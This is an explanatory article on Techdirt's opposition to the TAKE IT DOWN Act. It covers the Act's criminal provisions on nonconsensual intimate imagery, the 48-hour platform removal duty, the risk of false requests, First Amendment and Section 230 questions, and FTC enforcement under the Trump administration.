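# Techdirt's opposition to the TAKE IT DOWN Act

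## What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires and what Techdirt published about it

Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), formerly called revenge porn, means nude or sexual images of an identifiable person that someone publishes without that person's consent. The images can be real or fabricated. "Nudify" apps have made fabrication easy by using AI to turn an ordinary clothed photograph into a realistic nude with the same face, so victims may never have posed for an intimate picture or sent one to anybody.

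On 2 October 2023 Elliston Berry, then fourteen, woke to messages from a friend about fake nudes of her circulating online. A classmate had made them with an AI app from a photo on Instagram. Within a day, edited pictures of nine girls were going around her high school in Aledo, Texas, according to The Texas Tribune's *A Texas teen was the victim of fake AI nudes* (2025). In her Senate testimony, *Testimony of Ms. Elliston Berry* (2024), Berry said it took eight and a half months to get the images off Snapchat. Berry's mother and Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, told The Texas Tribune that the accounts came down only after Cruz had staff contact the company. Cruz called Berry "the impetus for this bill".

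By 2025 nearly every state already had a statute against NCII, and 30 states explicitly covered sexual deepfakes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Since 2022, the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images* had also let victims sue for actual damages or a fixed $150,000 when someone disclosed their intimate images. But it was unsettled whether that right extended to fabricated images, according to *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Victims also do not always know who posted the picture, and therefore whom to sue.

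President Donald Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. Section 2 makes publishing nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) a federal crime. Section 3 requires online platforms to run a notice-and-takedown system, under which they remove content after receiving a complaint, without a court order.

Techdirt is a US website that publishes technology policy news and commentary and has criticized copyright takedowns for about two decades. Mike Masnick founded it and writes many of its articles, and it also publishes guest pieces by lawyers and academics. The Techdirt writers who cover the Act agree that NCII is a serious harm. They object most to Section 3, and several of their objections depend on the Act's exact wording, so the enacted text is described first.

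### Section 2: the crimes

Section 2 of the U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) applies to any person who uses an online service to "knowingly publish" an intimate image of an identifiable individual. An individual is identifiable if their face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark, appears with the image. The Act takes its definition of "intimate" from the 2022 civil statute. An image is intimate if it shows uncovered genitals, the uncovered pubic area, anus or post-pubescent female nipple, sexual fluids, or sexually explicit conduct. A picture of someone in a bikini or underwear does not meet this definition.

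Where the image is real and shows an adult, prosecutors must prove four things besides knowing publication:

1. The image came from circumstances in which the publisher knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person depicted had a reasonable expectation of privacy.
2. The person did not voluntarily expose what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
3. What the image shows is not a matter of public concern.
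4. The publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, which may be psychological, financial or reputational.

The Act defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone made or altered with AI, other software or any other technological means, and that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not tell from an authentic one. An obvious cartoon or a clumsy paste-up therefore falls outside the offence. For forgeries of adults, the first element changes from an expectation of privacy to a lack of consent to publication, presumably because nobody can expect privacy in a scene that never took place. The other three elements stay the same.

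The offences involving minors are simpler. Prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. They do not have to prove anything about privacy, public concern or actual harm.

Agreeing to the making of an image, or sending it to someone else, does not by itself count as consent to its publication. The exceptions cover police and intelligence work, as well as reasonable good-faith disclosures to law enforcement, in legal proceedings, for medical, scientific or educational purposes, or to report unlawful content. People may also publish images of themselves, or disclose an image to help the person in it. The new offences also exclude child pornography because other federal statutes already punish it.

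Threats are crimes in their own right if the person making them means to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. The maximum prison terms, each of which a court may combine with a fine, are these:

| Offence | Adult depicted | Minor depicted |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real image or a digital forgery | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
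| Threatening to publish a digital forgery | 18 months | 30 months |

A court must also order restitution for the publication offences, and the offender forfeits the material and any proceeds.

Section 2 of the enacted text covers publishing a fake nude and threatening to publish one, but not merely making one, although other laws may apply to private images. *A Takedown Of The Take It Down Act*, a guest piece for Techdirt by the law professors Jess Miers and Eric Goldman, describes the Act more broadly, as criminalizing "creation, publication, and distribution".

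The Act does not define "publish," so the scope of the word is less certain. The Congressional Research Service observed that a court could apply the ordinary meaning and hold that sending an image to one other person by direct message is not publishing. However, at least one federal court has read publishing activity more broadly under a different part of the same communications statute.

### Section 3: the removal duty

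Section 3 applies to "covered platforms," which are websites, apps and other online services that serve the public and primarily provide a forum for user-generated content. The term also includes public services that publish or host NCII in the regular course of business, such as dedicated revenge porn sites. The definition sets no minimum size or revenue, so a hobby forum run by volunteers can qualify as well as Instagram.

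The Act excludes broadband providers, email, and services that consist mainly of content the provider has preselected, where any chat or comment function is incidental. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher on AI-generated sexual abuse imagery, pointed out in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that the last exclusion covers Techdirt, which publishes articles and lets readers comment on them. The Act has no separate exclusion for private messaging, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces Section 3, lists messaging and gaming platforms among the services the Act covers.

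Each covered platform must offer a removal process and explain it in plain language in a conspicuous place. A valid removal request is a written one that contains four items:

- a physical or electronic signature of the person depicted, or of someone authorized to act for that person;
- an identification of the image, with information "reasonably sufficient" for the platform to find it;
- a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform determine this;
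- contact details.

The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after receiving a valid request. Within the same period, it must also "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies".

The statute does not tell platforms how to look for copies. The usual technique is hash matching, in which software reduces each image to a short digital fingerprint, or hash, and compares the hashes, so nobody has to view the pictures. In *Take It Down Act Has Best Of Intentions, Worst Of Mechanisms*, Masnick quoted an analysis by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group that expected hash matching to count as a "reasonable effort" because large services already use it. The FTC has since suggested hashing, in its guide for businesses, to stop removed images from reappearing. It also recommends sharing the hashes with two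 existing voluntary programs: StopNCII.org, for images of adults, and a program for images of minors run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which is also called Take It Down but is separate from the Act. The FTC further advises platforms to give each request a tracking number and to make it easy for people without accounts to submit requests. These recommendations do not appear in the statute.

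The removal duty in Section 3 probably covers fabricated images as well as real ones. The Act defines a "digital forgery" as a type of "intimate visual depiction", the term Section 3 uses, and Section 2 adds the word "authentic" in its headings when it means real images alone. The FTC treats both kinds as covered. The Congressional Research Service noted, however, that a court could infer that Congress meant to leave forgeries out of Section 3, because Section 2 distinguishes the two terms and the removal duty mentions only intimate visual depictions.

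Section 3, which contains the removal duty, uses definitions from Section 2 but omits its public-concern test and list of exceptions. There is also no procedure for the uploader to contest a removal and no penalty for a false request, although the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), the older notice-and-takedown law for copyright, has some version of both.

The Act shields a platform from liability for removing material in good faith, based on facts that made unlawful publication apparent, even if the image later proves lawful. It has no equivalent protection for a platform that reviews a request in good faith and wrongly leaves the image up. Such a platform has to rely on the word "reasonably", because the Act defines the violation as a failure to "reasonably comply".

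### Who can punish a platform, and how

Failure to comply with Section 3 counts as a violation of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices. The general law on such violations, not the Act, sets the civil penalty, which the FTC (2026) put at up to $53,088 per violation when the platforms' duties took effect. The FTC can also enforce Section 3 against non-profits, which the FTC Act does not usually cover, so a non-profit that runs a public discussion forum faces the same duty and penalty as a commercial one. Section 3 gives the person depicted no right to sue the platform.

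The Act's prison terms are all in Section 2, which covers publishing nonconsensual intimate images and threatening to publish them. Section 3, which covers removal requests to platforms, has none. Masnick's April 2025 post, *Congress Moving Forward On Unconstitutional Take It Down Act*, conflates the two sections when it warns that people who file bogus claims will now be able to "threaten prison time" and refers to "criminal charges over content removals". A removal request does not carry that threat on its own. If a platform ignores a valid request, the prescribed consequence is an FTC case for money.

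Masnick's wording reflects a narrower but reasonable worry that a platform might itself "knowingly publish" an image by leaving it online after someone has reported it. Miers and Goldman argue that a removal request could supply the knowledge a prosecutor needs. Section 230, the 1996 law that generally shields online services from liability for what users post, would not help, because it does not apply to federal criminal law. The Act does carry over a 1996 defence for services that only provide access to systems outside their control, but the Congressional Research Service reads that defence as depending on who owns or controls the site, so it fits a social media company poorly. Even so, missing a deadline would not be enough for a conviction. The charge would be publication, and the government would have to prove every element of Section 2 beyond a reasonable doubt.

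### From bill to law

Cruz introduced the bill in 2024 with Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator from Minnesota. The Senate passed it unanimously that year, but it never reached a House floor vote. In December its sponsors had it included in a 1,547-page stopgap bill to fund the government. The Senate Commerce Committee announced in *Multiple Cruz-Led, Bipartisan Bills Included in End-of-Congress Legislation* that the measure was on track to become law within the week. Axios (2024) reported on 19 December that House Speaker Mike Johnson had withdrawn the spending deal after Elon Musk and a number of Republicans attacked it, and that the replacement no longer contained the Act.

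The sponsors reintroduced the bill in the new Congress, and the Senate passed it on 13 February 2025, again unanimously. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap endorsed it. The House approved it by 409 votes to 2 on 28 April, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge issued a statement that day cautioning about privacy and free speech. The two votes against came from Republicans Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Eric Burlison of Missouri, who argued that the bill could lead to censorship. Section 2 took effect when Trump signed the bill on 19 May. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up their removal process.

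### Techdirt's main pieces on the Act

- **December 2024, Mike Masnick,** *Take It Down Act Has Best Of Intentions, Worst Of Mechanisms*. The aim is good, but people will abuse any system that removes content under legal threat, and the bill ignores false notices.
- **March 2025, Mike Masnick,** *Trump Promises To Abuse Take It Down Act For Censorship*. Trump's remark to Congress about using the bill "for myself too" bears out the December warning.
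- **April 2025, Mike Masnick,** *Congress Moving Forward On Unconstitutional Take It Down Act*. The bill violates the First Amendment and passes over voluntary removal systems that already work.
- **June 2025, Jess Miers and Eric Goldman,** *A Takedown Of The Take It Down Act*. The removal system is worse designed than the DMCA's and hands the FTC great leverage over online services. Miers wrote most of the piece, which first appeared on Goldman's blog.
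- **May 2026, Riana Pfefferkorn,** *Hey Platforms: Add TAKE IT DOWN To Your Transparency Reports*. The law may help victims, invite abuse or do both, and only figures from the platforms can settle which.

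## The 48-hour deadline and the risk of false removal requests

In December 2024, Masnick warned in Techdirt that any system for forcing removals "will inevitably be abused". His warning is based more on how people behave than on this particular law. Someone who wants a lawful post gone will call it NCII, and the platform will delete it because checking is slow and refusing is risky. He complained that the bill "just assumes all notices will be valid".

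Section 3 of the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires a platform to remove an image only if it is intimate and the request comes from the person depicted or someone that person has authorized. A platform therefore has no duty to comply with an impostor's request. But it has only 48 hours to determine whether the requester is an impostor, and the Act neither provides a way to check nor penalizes impostors for making requests.

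### What a platform has to decide

In his half of the Miers and Goldman piece, Goldman lists what a platform must settle before the deadline:

1. Can it find the item?
2. Is anyone in the item identifiable?
3. Is the requester that person?
4. Does the item show an intimate image of the requester?
5. Did the requester consent? (Goldman writes of consent to the depiction, but the Act asks about consent to publication.)
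6. Does some legal protection, such as the First Amendment, cover the item anyway?
7. Are there copies? Each one needs the same review, because a copy may appear in a different context, such as a still in a documentary.

Someone who opens the link can usually tell in seconds whether the picture shows nudity and an identifiable person. It is much harder to tell whether that person is the requester and whether they consented to publication, because the platform does not know what the requester looks like and nothing in a picture shows consent.

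Suppose a volunteer runs a photography forum. On Friday at 18:00 an email arrives about a nude portrait that a member posted three years ago. The writer signs with a name, links to the picture, states that she is the model and never agreed to its publication, and gives a webmail address. The email contains all four items the Act requires, and the Act makes no exception for weekends, so the deadline is Sunday at 18:00.

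The volunteer can see that the picture is a nude with a recognizable face. He could ask the person requesting removal for identification, but a real victim might reasonably refuse to send it to a stranger who runs a website. He could also ask the photographer, who may have a signed release but may not read the message until Monday. Then he has to search three years of posts for copies.

Deleting the picture takes the unpaid volunteer a minute and has almost no downside for him. The Act protects good-faith removals where the unlawful publication is apparent, and Goldman points out that services already face little liability for taking content down. The expected cost of refusing is the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. The maximum is $53,088 per violation, so, using illustrative odds, the expected cost is about $53 at a 0.1% chance of the full penalty, $531 at 1% and $5,309 at 10%.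 At 1%, the volunteer would have to value a stranger's old post at more than $531 to keep it up.

This calculation leaves out legal fees for answering an FTC inquiry, which the volunteer could face even without a penalty. The 1% estimate may also be too high, because the FTC has little reason to pursue a hobby site over one doubtful request, and the penalty could be less than the $53,088 maximum. The calculation also omits the harm to the model if her request is true and the loss to the photographer if it is false. If it is true, leaving the picture up for a weekend could harm her far more than hiding it would harm the photographer. It is therefore sensible to hide the picture while checking. The Act does not stop the volunteer from restoring it later, but it gives him no protection if that decision turns out to be wrong.

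The risk of refusing also depends on what the picture shows. If the email had complained about a clothed portrait, there would be almost no risk. Miers writes that services "must defer to the requester's characterization of the content", but the Act contains no such rule. The FTC advises platforms that leave content up to tell the requester why, which makes sense only if platforms may sometimes refuse.

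### The comparison with the DMCA

Techdirt's writers treat the DMCA as a trial run for this law. Goldman calls the new system "1000x worse".

| | DMCA | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the request | Identifies the copyrighted work and the alleged copy, with information "reasonably sufficient" to locate the copy | Identifies the image, with information "reasonably sufficient" to locate it |
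| Perjury statement | Sender swears to be authorized to act for the copyright owner | None |
| Liability for false notices | Injured parties can sue over knowing misrepresentations | None in the Act |
| Counter-notice | Uploader can dispute the removal, and the platform gets immunity for restoring the content | None |
| Duty to find copies | None | "Reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies" within 48 hours |
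| Consequence of refusal | Platform loses its safe harbor, so the copyright owner can sue it for infringement | Refusing a valid request is itself a violation, which the FTC can penalize |

The DMCA and the TAKE IT DOWN Act both use the phrase "reasonably sufficient" to describe how precisely a notice must locate the content. Goldman and Miers say the DMCA requires much more precision, but that difference comes from the courts, some of which have rejected vague copyright notices. One court held that screenshots of search results did not locate the material well enough. Judges could read the new Act the same way.

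The DMCA's other safeguards are weak in practice. Goldman knows of no perjury prosecution for an overreaching notice and calls the right to sue over false ones "a complete failure". *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) reports that, according to online services, uploaders rarely use counter-notices. Refusing a copyright notice can also ruin a platform, because any copyright owner can sue and statutory damages are high, whereas only the FTC can enforce Section 3. The "1000x" figure is rhetoric, but the Act still compares unfavourably with the DMCA, mainly because a platform that wants to correct a mistake has no protected way to do it.

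Congress could add a counter-notice process. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, the 2026 version of that bill, which deals with digital replicas of people, includes one modelled on the DMCA's. But an exact copy of the DMCA process would work badly for NCII. Under the DMCA, disputed content goes back up after at least ten business days unless the complainant sues. To keep her nude photograph offline, a victim would have to sue someone who may already have lied about consent.

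### How often copyright notices are wrong

Masnick also cites a "huge 2016 study" by Urban and colleagues. They randomly sampled 1,826 of the more than 108 million removal requests from six months of 2013 in Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices. A team of legal researchers then compared each sampled request with the content it targeted.

The reviewers found that 28.4% of the requests raised clear questions about their validity. In 4.2%, the targeted content plainly did not match the copyrighted work. For example, one notice meant to protect Usher's songs targeted the film *The House of Usher*. Another 7.3% targeted possible fair use, which is reuse that copyright law permits. Google still acted on 97.5% of requests, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*.

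Masnick overstated the study's findings when he wrote that it found abuse so frequent "as to question the validity of the entire notice-and-takedown procedure". Urban and colleagues called the requests questionable, not invalid, and many of the problems they describe look like careless automation. They also concluded that some of the system's most basic features were working well. Nearly all the requests went to Google's web search, so the percentage does not describe takedown notices in general. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* raises this objection. Google helped fund the research, although the researchers say it had no influence on the results. The true share of bad requests may be higher than reported, because the researchers gave senders the benefit of the doubt when the targeted content had already disappeared.

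Their smaller sample, of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, is closer to the situation under the Act because most of the senders were individuals or small businesses acting for themselves. In this sample, 70.2% of requests were questionable. One woman, whom the researchers call Ella Miller, sent more than half of the sample, using copyright forms mainly against online posts she considered defamatory or harassing. Without her requests, the figure was 36.8%.

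Miller supports Masnick's general point that people will use whatever removal form works. But 6.1% of the other senders' requests were privacy complaints, typically from people who wanted a photograph of themselves removed from search results. These count as misuse because they were made under copyright law, which was the wrong law. If any of the photographs were intimate, complaints about them could be valid under the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

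So the copyright percentages cannot be used to predict false requests under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Software that searches for song titles makes mistakes that a person reporting her own picture would not make, and a reviewer can recognize a nude much faster than a fair use. But a reviewer cannot tell from the image whether the person in it consented. Goldman expects anti-pornography campaigners to send automated requests against adult sites, and those would be harder for a reviewer to reject than a copyright notice that confuses a singer with a film. Evidence on platforms wrongly leaving up unlawful content is also thin. In its 2021 survey of research on over-removal, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society noted the need for more data from people harmed by unlawful content, including data on such cases.

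### Two bad notices from 2026

Masnick described a successful false notice in Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (April 2026). Press Gazette, which covers the news industry, had published an investigation of Clickout Media, a company that buys news sites and fills them with gambling links. Within days Google dropped it from search results because an anonymous complainant had accused Press Gazette of copying an unrelated article in The Verge "word for word". Google also dropped a different publication's follow-up after another complaint. Masnick does not claim to know who sent the complaints.

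To try this under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the complainant would have had to claim that an article about gambling links contained a nude picture of them. Anyone who opened the page could see that it did not, so the request would work only if Google removed the page without looking. The Act may not cover search engines, although Miers thinks it probably does. If the request did work, Press Gazette could not send a counter-notice, because the Act does not provide for one.

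The other case shows that platforms do sometimes act on notices without checking them. Geigner (2026) reported in the Techdirt post *Take-Two’s Leak Burying DMCA Attempts Snared GameStop & Gaming Journalist* that X locked the games journalist Stephen Totilo out of his account in August. Totilo had posted screenshots of two public court orders and a tweet. A contractor for the game publisher Take-Two reported them on a copyright form but cited a trademark, and certified the notice under penalty of perjury. X restored the account after Totilo complained to the company and on the site.

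The perjury statement did not prevent that notice, and in Geigner's account, complaining got the post back. A ten-second review by a person would have done more than either of the safeguards Masnick wants. Such a review would also catch a false TAKE IT DOWN request against court documents, but not one against a performer's consensual video, where the nudity is real and only the claim about consent is false. Lawful sexual material is therefore more vulnerable to false requests than journalism of the kind in these two cases.

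### Small forums and the search for copies

Masnick worries about "a local book club forum or a citywide gardening forum". Most of the services that Urban and colleagues surveyed received few copyright notices and reviewed them by hand, which suggests that a quiet forum might go years without a request. The forum must still publish a removal process and have somebody read the messages every weekend. It is also vulnerable to a single determined sender. Miller, for example, sent Google's services nearly a million requests in six months. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in February 2025 that small providers would have to comply too quickly to verify claims.

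Masnick also claims that "basically every website" will have to buy "proactive scanning software", but this goes beyond the Act's text. The Act requires reasonable efforts, and only for known identical copies. A hobby forum can find exact duplicates of a file with free tools. Finding resized or cropped versions takes more sophisticated matching, but those versions probably aren't "identical". The Act also doesn't require platforms to screen future uploads. Goldman himself notes that an uploader could apparently post the same image again after each removal, and the platform could wait for a new request every time.

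Sites do have reason to be unsure what counts as reasonable efforts, though. At one point in its guidance, the FTC tells businesses that they "must find and remove" copies within 48 hours, which sounds stricter than reasonable efforts. In June 2026, after that guidance came out, the law firm Orrick's briefing *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) still listed the meaning of reasonable efforts as unsettled. Miers fears that cautious sites will delete whole folders or accounts instead of searching them, which would be easier for a volunteer without technical help.

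### Encrypted services

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it. The company that carries the message therefore cannot check whether a reported picture is intimate or search other conversations for copies. The Act has no exemption for such services. EFF and Miers warn that companies might abandon encryption to comply, which would expose everyone's private messages, including those of victims.

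An encrypted service would have several defenses against the FTC. Section 3 applies to images "published on the covered platform", and a picture sent to one person may not be published. A copy that the company cannot see is hardly a "known" one. The Act punishes a failure to "reasonably comply", which seems a poor description of a company that could not have complied. No single phrase settles the matter, and a company would be taking a risk by relying on them. Congress could have removed that risk by adding one sentence to the Act.

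### Prison and the "duty of care"

Besides its misplaced warning about prison, Masnick's April 2025 Techdirt post refers to vague "duty of care" requirements. That phrase usually means a general obligation to protect users from harm. It does not appear in the Act, which requires platforms to set up a process and respond to particular requests.

Miers is more careful about whether a removal request could expose the platform to prosecution. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court held that a service is not liable for aiding its users' harmful conduct just because it is generally aware of that conduct. A request about a particular image might take a platform outside that ruling, but Miers calls the answer "not clear". Miers also asks whether a request about one upload gives a platform knowledge of the same user's later uploads. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs “Take It Down Act”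 Into Law* (2025), another law firm's briefing, the criminal provisions appear to target the users who post images, not the platforms.

Even under Miers's theory, a platform commits no crime by refusing a request to remove a picture published with consent. The danger is in rejecting a valid request by mistake. A platform that cannot tell valid requests from false ones may still delete the pictures in both cases.

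### The case for a removal duty

Elliston Berry's long wait for Snapchat to act shows why supporters wanted a deadline. In *Why Congress Is On Sound Legal Footing*, the lawyer Slade Bond (2025) argued that large companies had failed to act on their own. He cited a CBS investigation that found many AI-manipulated images on Facebook months after Meta's oversight board had criticized the company's rules.

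Bond is less convincing on misuse. He cites the government's high burden of proof, but that protects criminal defendants, not an uploader whose picture a platform has deleted. He also says the Act's definition of an intimate image excludes commercial pornography and matters of public concern. The 2022 civil statute has those exclusions, but they limit who can sue and are not part of the definition that Section 3 borrows.

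His concern about burdening victims is sound. A woman cannot easily prove that she never consented, and making her send identity documents to every site that hosts her picture would deter many genuine requests. Other safeguards would burden her much less. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which Masnick quotes, wanted requesters to swear that they are authorized to file, which an honest victim could do with one more signature. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which represents victims, also objected to the removal part of the bill. It supported much of the criminal part but said the removal part "lacks adequate safeguards against abuse".

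Masnick's alternative is to build on two voluntary hash-sharing schemes, StopNCII.org and the Take It Down program of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). He called them "proven approaches" in April, though he had conceded in another Techdirt post a month earlier that they "aren't perfect solutions". Their main weakness is that they work only on sites that join, and a site that makes its money from NCII has no reason to join. NCMEC does not regard its service as a substitute for the law. *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact*, published on NCMEC's Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy, describes the removal duty as important for compelling platforms to act.

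Miers gives another reason to doubt that the duty was necessary. MrDeepfakes, one of the most notorious sites for sexual deepfakes, closed before the Act took effect, and lawsuits by San Francisco's city attorney led at least ten similar sites to shut down. The lawsuits are good evidence that existing law could reach some of the worst operators. The closure of MrDeepfakes is weaker evidence. Miers calls it a "FOSTA-SESTA-style outcome", after the 2018 sex-trafficking law that drove whole categories of speech offline, and if the site closed because the new law was coming, the law was partly responsible.

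Closures also have limited reach. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) suggests that neither shutting sites nor passing laws will end the supply. Shutting a deepfake site does not remove the copies that users have already posted elsewhere. A victim in Berry's position needs a response from the platform showing her picture, and before May 2026 no federal law set a deadline for one.

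## The First Amendment and enforcement by the Trump administration's FTC

A law that makes a website delete a picture restricts speech, so the removal requirement raises a First Amendment question even when the request is honest. Masnick wrote in Techdirt in March 2025 that the bill "almost certainly violates the First Amendment". He took most of the argument from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), quoting its analysis at length.

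CDT itself was more cautious. It wrote of "complex questions" and left open whether a narrow removal mandate with proper safeguards could survive in court. It mainly objected that platforms would have to remove reported images before any court had decided whether they were NCII, illegal, or protected by the First Amendment. It also criticized the removal provision for omitting the public-concern test.

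Brown's article for the libertarian magazine Reason, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions*, quotes a February 2025 letter to senators from CDT and other civil liberties groups. The groups complained that the removal provisions also lacked the criminal provisions' exception for consensual commercial pornography.

### Why the First Amendment may protect some NCII

The First Amendment does not protect certain categories of speech, including obscenity, child sexual abuse material, defamation and speech integral to a crime. Some NCII falls into one of these categories, but a genuine nude photograph of an adult often does not. Nudity alone is not obscene under the Supreme Court's test, and a genuine photograph is not defamatory on its own because defamation requires a false statement.

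Publishing an intimate photograph without consent can be cruel and still have some public value. Goldman calls his example "the Anthony Weiner problem", after a New York congressman who sent women sexual messages and at first denied it. A woman who received an explicit picture from a politician might want to publish it to prove that he was lying. She could be protected from prosecution under Section 2 if the picture was a matter of public concern, but the politician could still send an entirely truthful removal request, and the platform would have to delete the picture within 48 hours. She could still post a censored copy, which would not meet the Act's definition of an intimate image.

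Congress could copy the public-concern test into Section 3 fairly easily, although platforms would then have to apply it. An exception for commercial pornography would need more care, because performers can be victims too. Miers worries that Section 2's wording could already deny protection to anyone who has ever sold intimate content, even when someone leaks a private picture of them. The 2022 civil statute is a better model. It bars lawsuits over commercial pornography unless the material was produced by force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion, according to the text on FindLaw.

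### The victims' group that opposed the bill

Digital rights groups often oppose laws that make platforms remove content. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative's (CCRI) objections are more striking because it represents victims and promotes its own model law against NCII. In a statement Masnick reproduced in Techdirt, CCRI backed the criminal provision on authentic images, which closely resembles its model law and state laws that courts have upheld, but did not endorse the provision on digital forgeries.

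CCRI objected that the removal provision lacked safeguards against abuse. It also called the provision unconstitutionally vague, because people and platforms would struggle to understand what it required, and overbroad, because it reached well beyond unlawful images. The group wrote that these flaws would be alarming under any government but were "fatal" under an administration committed to enforcing laws selectively for political purposes. It feared for LGBTQ+ people and people of color in particular, and concluded that it could not support the bill.

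Masnick opened the same post by claiming that the people the bill was meant to help opposed it. That is too sweeping, since Berry and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children both supported the bill.

### What Slade Bond's defence answers

Bond argues that the First Amendment does not protect NCII at all, and that the bill would survive close scrutiny even if it did. The first claim is too broad. He is right that CSAM and images used for extortion are unprotected. But he also describes NCII as integral to violating the laws that ban it, which is circular because Congress cannot remove speech's protection just by making its publication a crime. Finally, he calls the remaining images obscene, but many of them are not.

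His second claim is stronger, at least for Section 2. Protecting privacy is a serious government interest, and the elements a prosecutor has to prove keep the offence fairly narrow. Vermont's Supreme Court upheld a state NCII statute in *State v. VanBuren* without treating the images as an unprotected category, which suggests a carefully limited criminal law can survive First Amendment review. However, the limits Bond lists are all in the criminal part, and none restricts what a person can have removed under Section 3.

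Bond does correct one mistake by some critics, who had claimed that the removal part leaves "intimate visual depiction" undefined and might cover any sexual content. The Act uses the same definition throughout. He also points out that NCII silences its victims, which Techdirt's writers mostly neglect. A woman who leaves social media because strangers keep posting her picture has lost some of her ability to speak, and removing the picture may restore it.

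Supporters could add that the government must go to court to collect a civil penalty, so a platform that considers a request invalid can refuse it and defend that decision before a judge. This partly answers CDT's complaint about removal without a court ruling, but it only helps if the platform is willing to go to court, and the person who posted the picture gets no hearing either way.

Miers also objects that under the Act's criminal provisions, a person can be guilty because they "should have known" that an image was private. She expects the rules on forgeries of minors to fail under *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the 2002 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography. The comparison is weak because the provisions the Court struck down covered images involving no real child, and the Court did not rule on altered pictures of real children. A digital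 forgery under the Act must depict an identifiable person.

### The unresolved conflict with Section 230

Section 3 penalizes a service for continuing to host what a user posted, a kind of liability that Section 230 generally rules out. Miers and Goldman leave open which law prevails. Goldman considers the conflict obvious but sees two ways a court could get around it. It could decide that Congress implicitly amended Section 230 by passing a later law, or it could follow *FTC v. LeadClick*, which he summarizes as holding that the FTC Act punishes a company for its own conduct and not for other people's content. He thinks that reasoning would be "objectively unreasonable" here, since the conduct in question is leaving other people's content up.

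The implied amendment argument seems more likely to succeed, because if Section 230 prevailed, Section 3 would have almost no effect on ordinary platforms, and courts try to avoid reading a new statute as pointless. In the law review note *Take It Down or Take It Too Far?*, Greeno (2025) argues that the Act conflicts with the policy purposes of Section 230 and could chill speech, but that a few simple changes would help it withstand a constitutional challenge.

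Goldman did not expect the courts to rule quickly. He thought the major services would avoid suing because they did not want to provoke Trump, so a ruling might have to wait until the FTC pursued a company with the money and motivation to fight.

### How one missed request gives the FTC leverage

Goldman's main worry about the FTC is what it can obtain without winning or even bringing a case. Suppose an art-sharing site handles a thousand removal requests in a year and wrongly rejects one. Because the Act sets no minimum number of failures, that single mistake might support an enforcement action. The person whose request was rejected complains to the FTC, which opens an investigation.

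The FTC can then ask for all thousand requests and the site's decision on each. It can demand the reason for every refusal and dispute the refusal. It can ask how the site searched for copies and argue that any missed copy shows a lack of reasonable effort. The site has to pay lawyers throughout, and its staff have to explain editorial decisions to a government agency.

A site can end an FTC investigation by agreeing to remove more content, but it is better for business to ban nudity in advance and avoid an investigation altogether. Goldman imagines an FTC that wants to reduce pornography generally. It would not need a statute against pornography, because sites that feared an inquiry would delete lawful material themselves. Brown similarly calls the Act a possible "jawboning tool", a way for officials to pressure companies informally.

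The Act gives the site some protection by requiring only reasonable compliance, a standard the site could well meet despite one honest mistake in a thousand decisions. The site could also resist an excessive demand for documents, since the FTC needs a court order to enforce one. Large companies can afford to use these protections, but the photography forum's volunteer, or a small site with one part-time lawyer, would probably settle.

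### How far the president controls the FTC

This leverage matters more if the president can decide how the FTC uses it. Congress designed the agency to be partly independent. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of the grounds for removal listed in the FTC Act. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The justices held, by six votes to three, that the limit on removal violated the separation of powers.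 They overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners.

The president can therefore fire a commissioner for bringing a case he dislikes, or for refusing to bring one he wants. No Democrat has replaced the commissioners Trump fired. *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* (Godoy, 2026), a Reuters article from 1 December 2026, reported that Chris Mufarrige, Trump's nominee for an open seat, would be the third Republican on the commission. Mufarrige already runs the FTC's consumer protection work. The party limit would stop Trump from adding a fourth Republican, but it does not require him to fill the other two seats.

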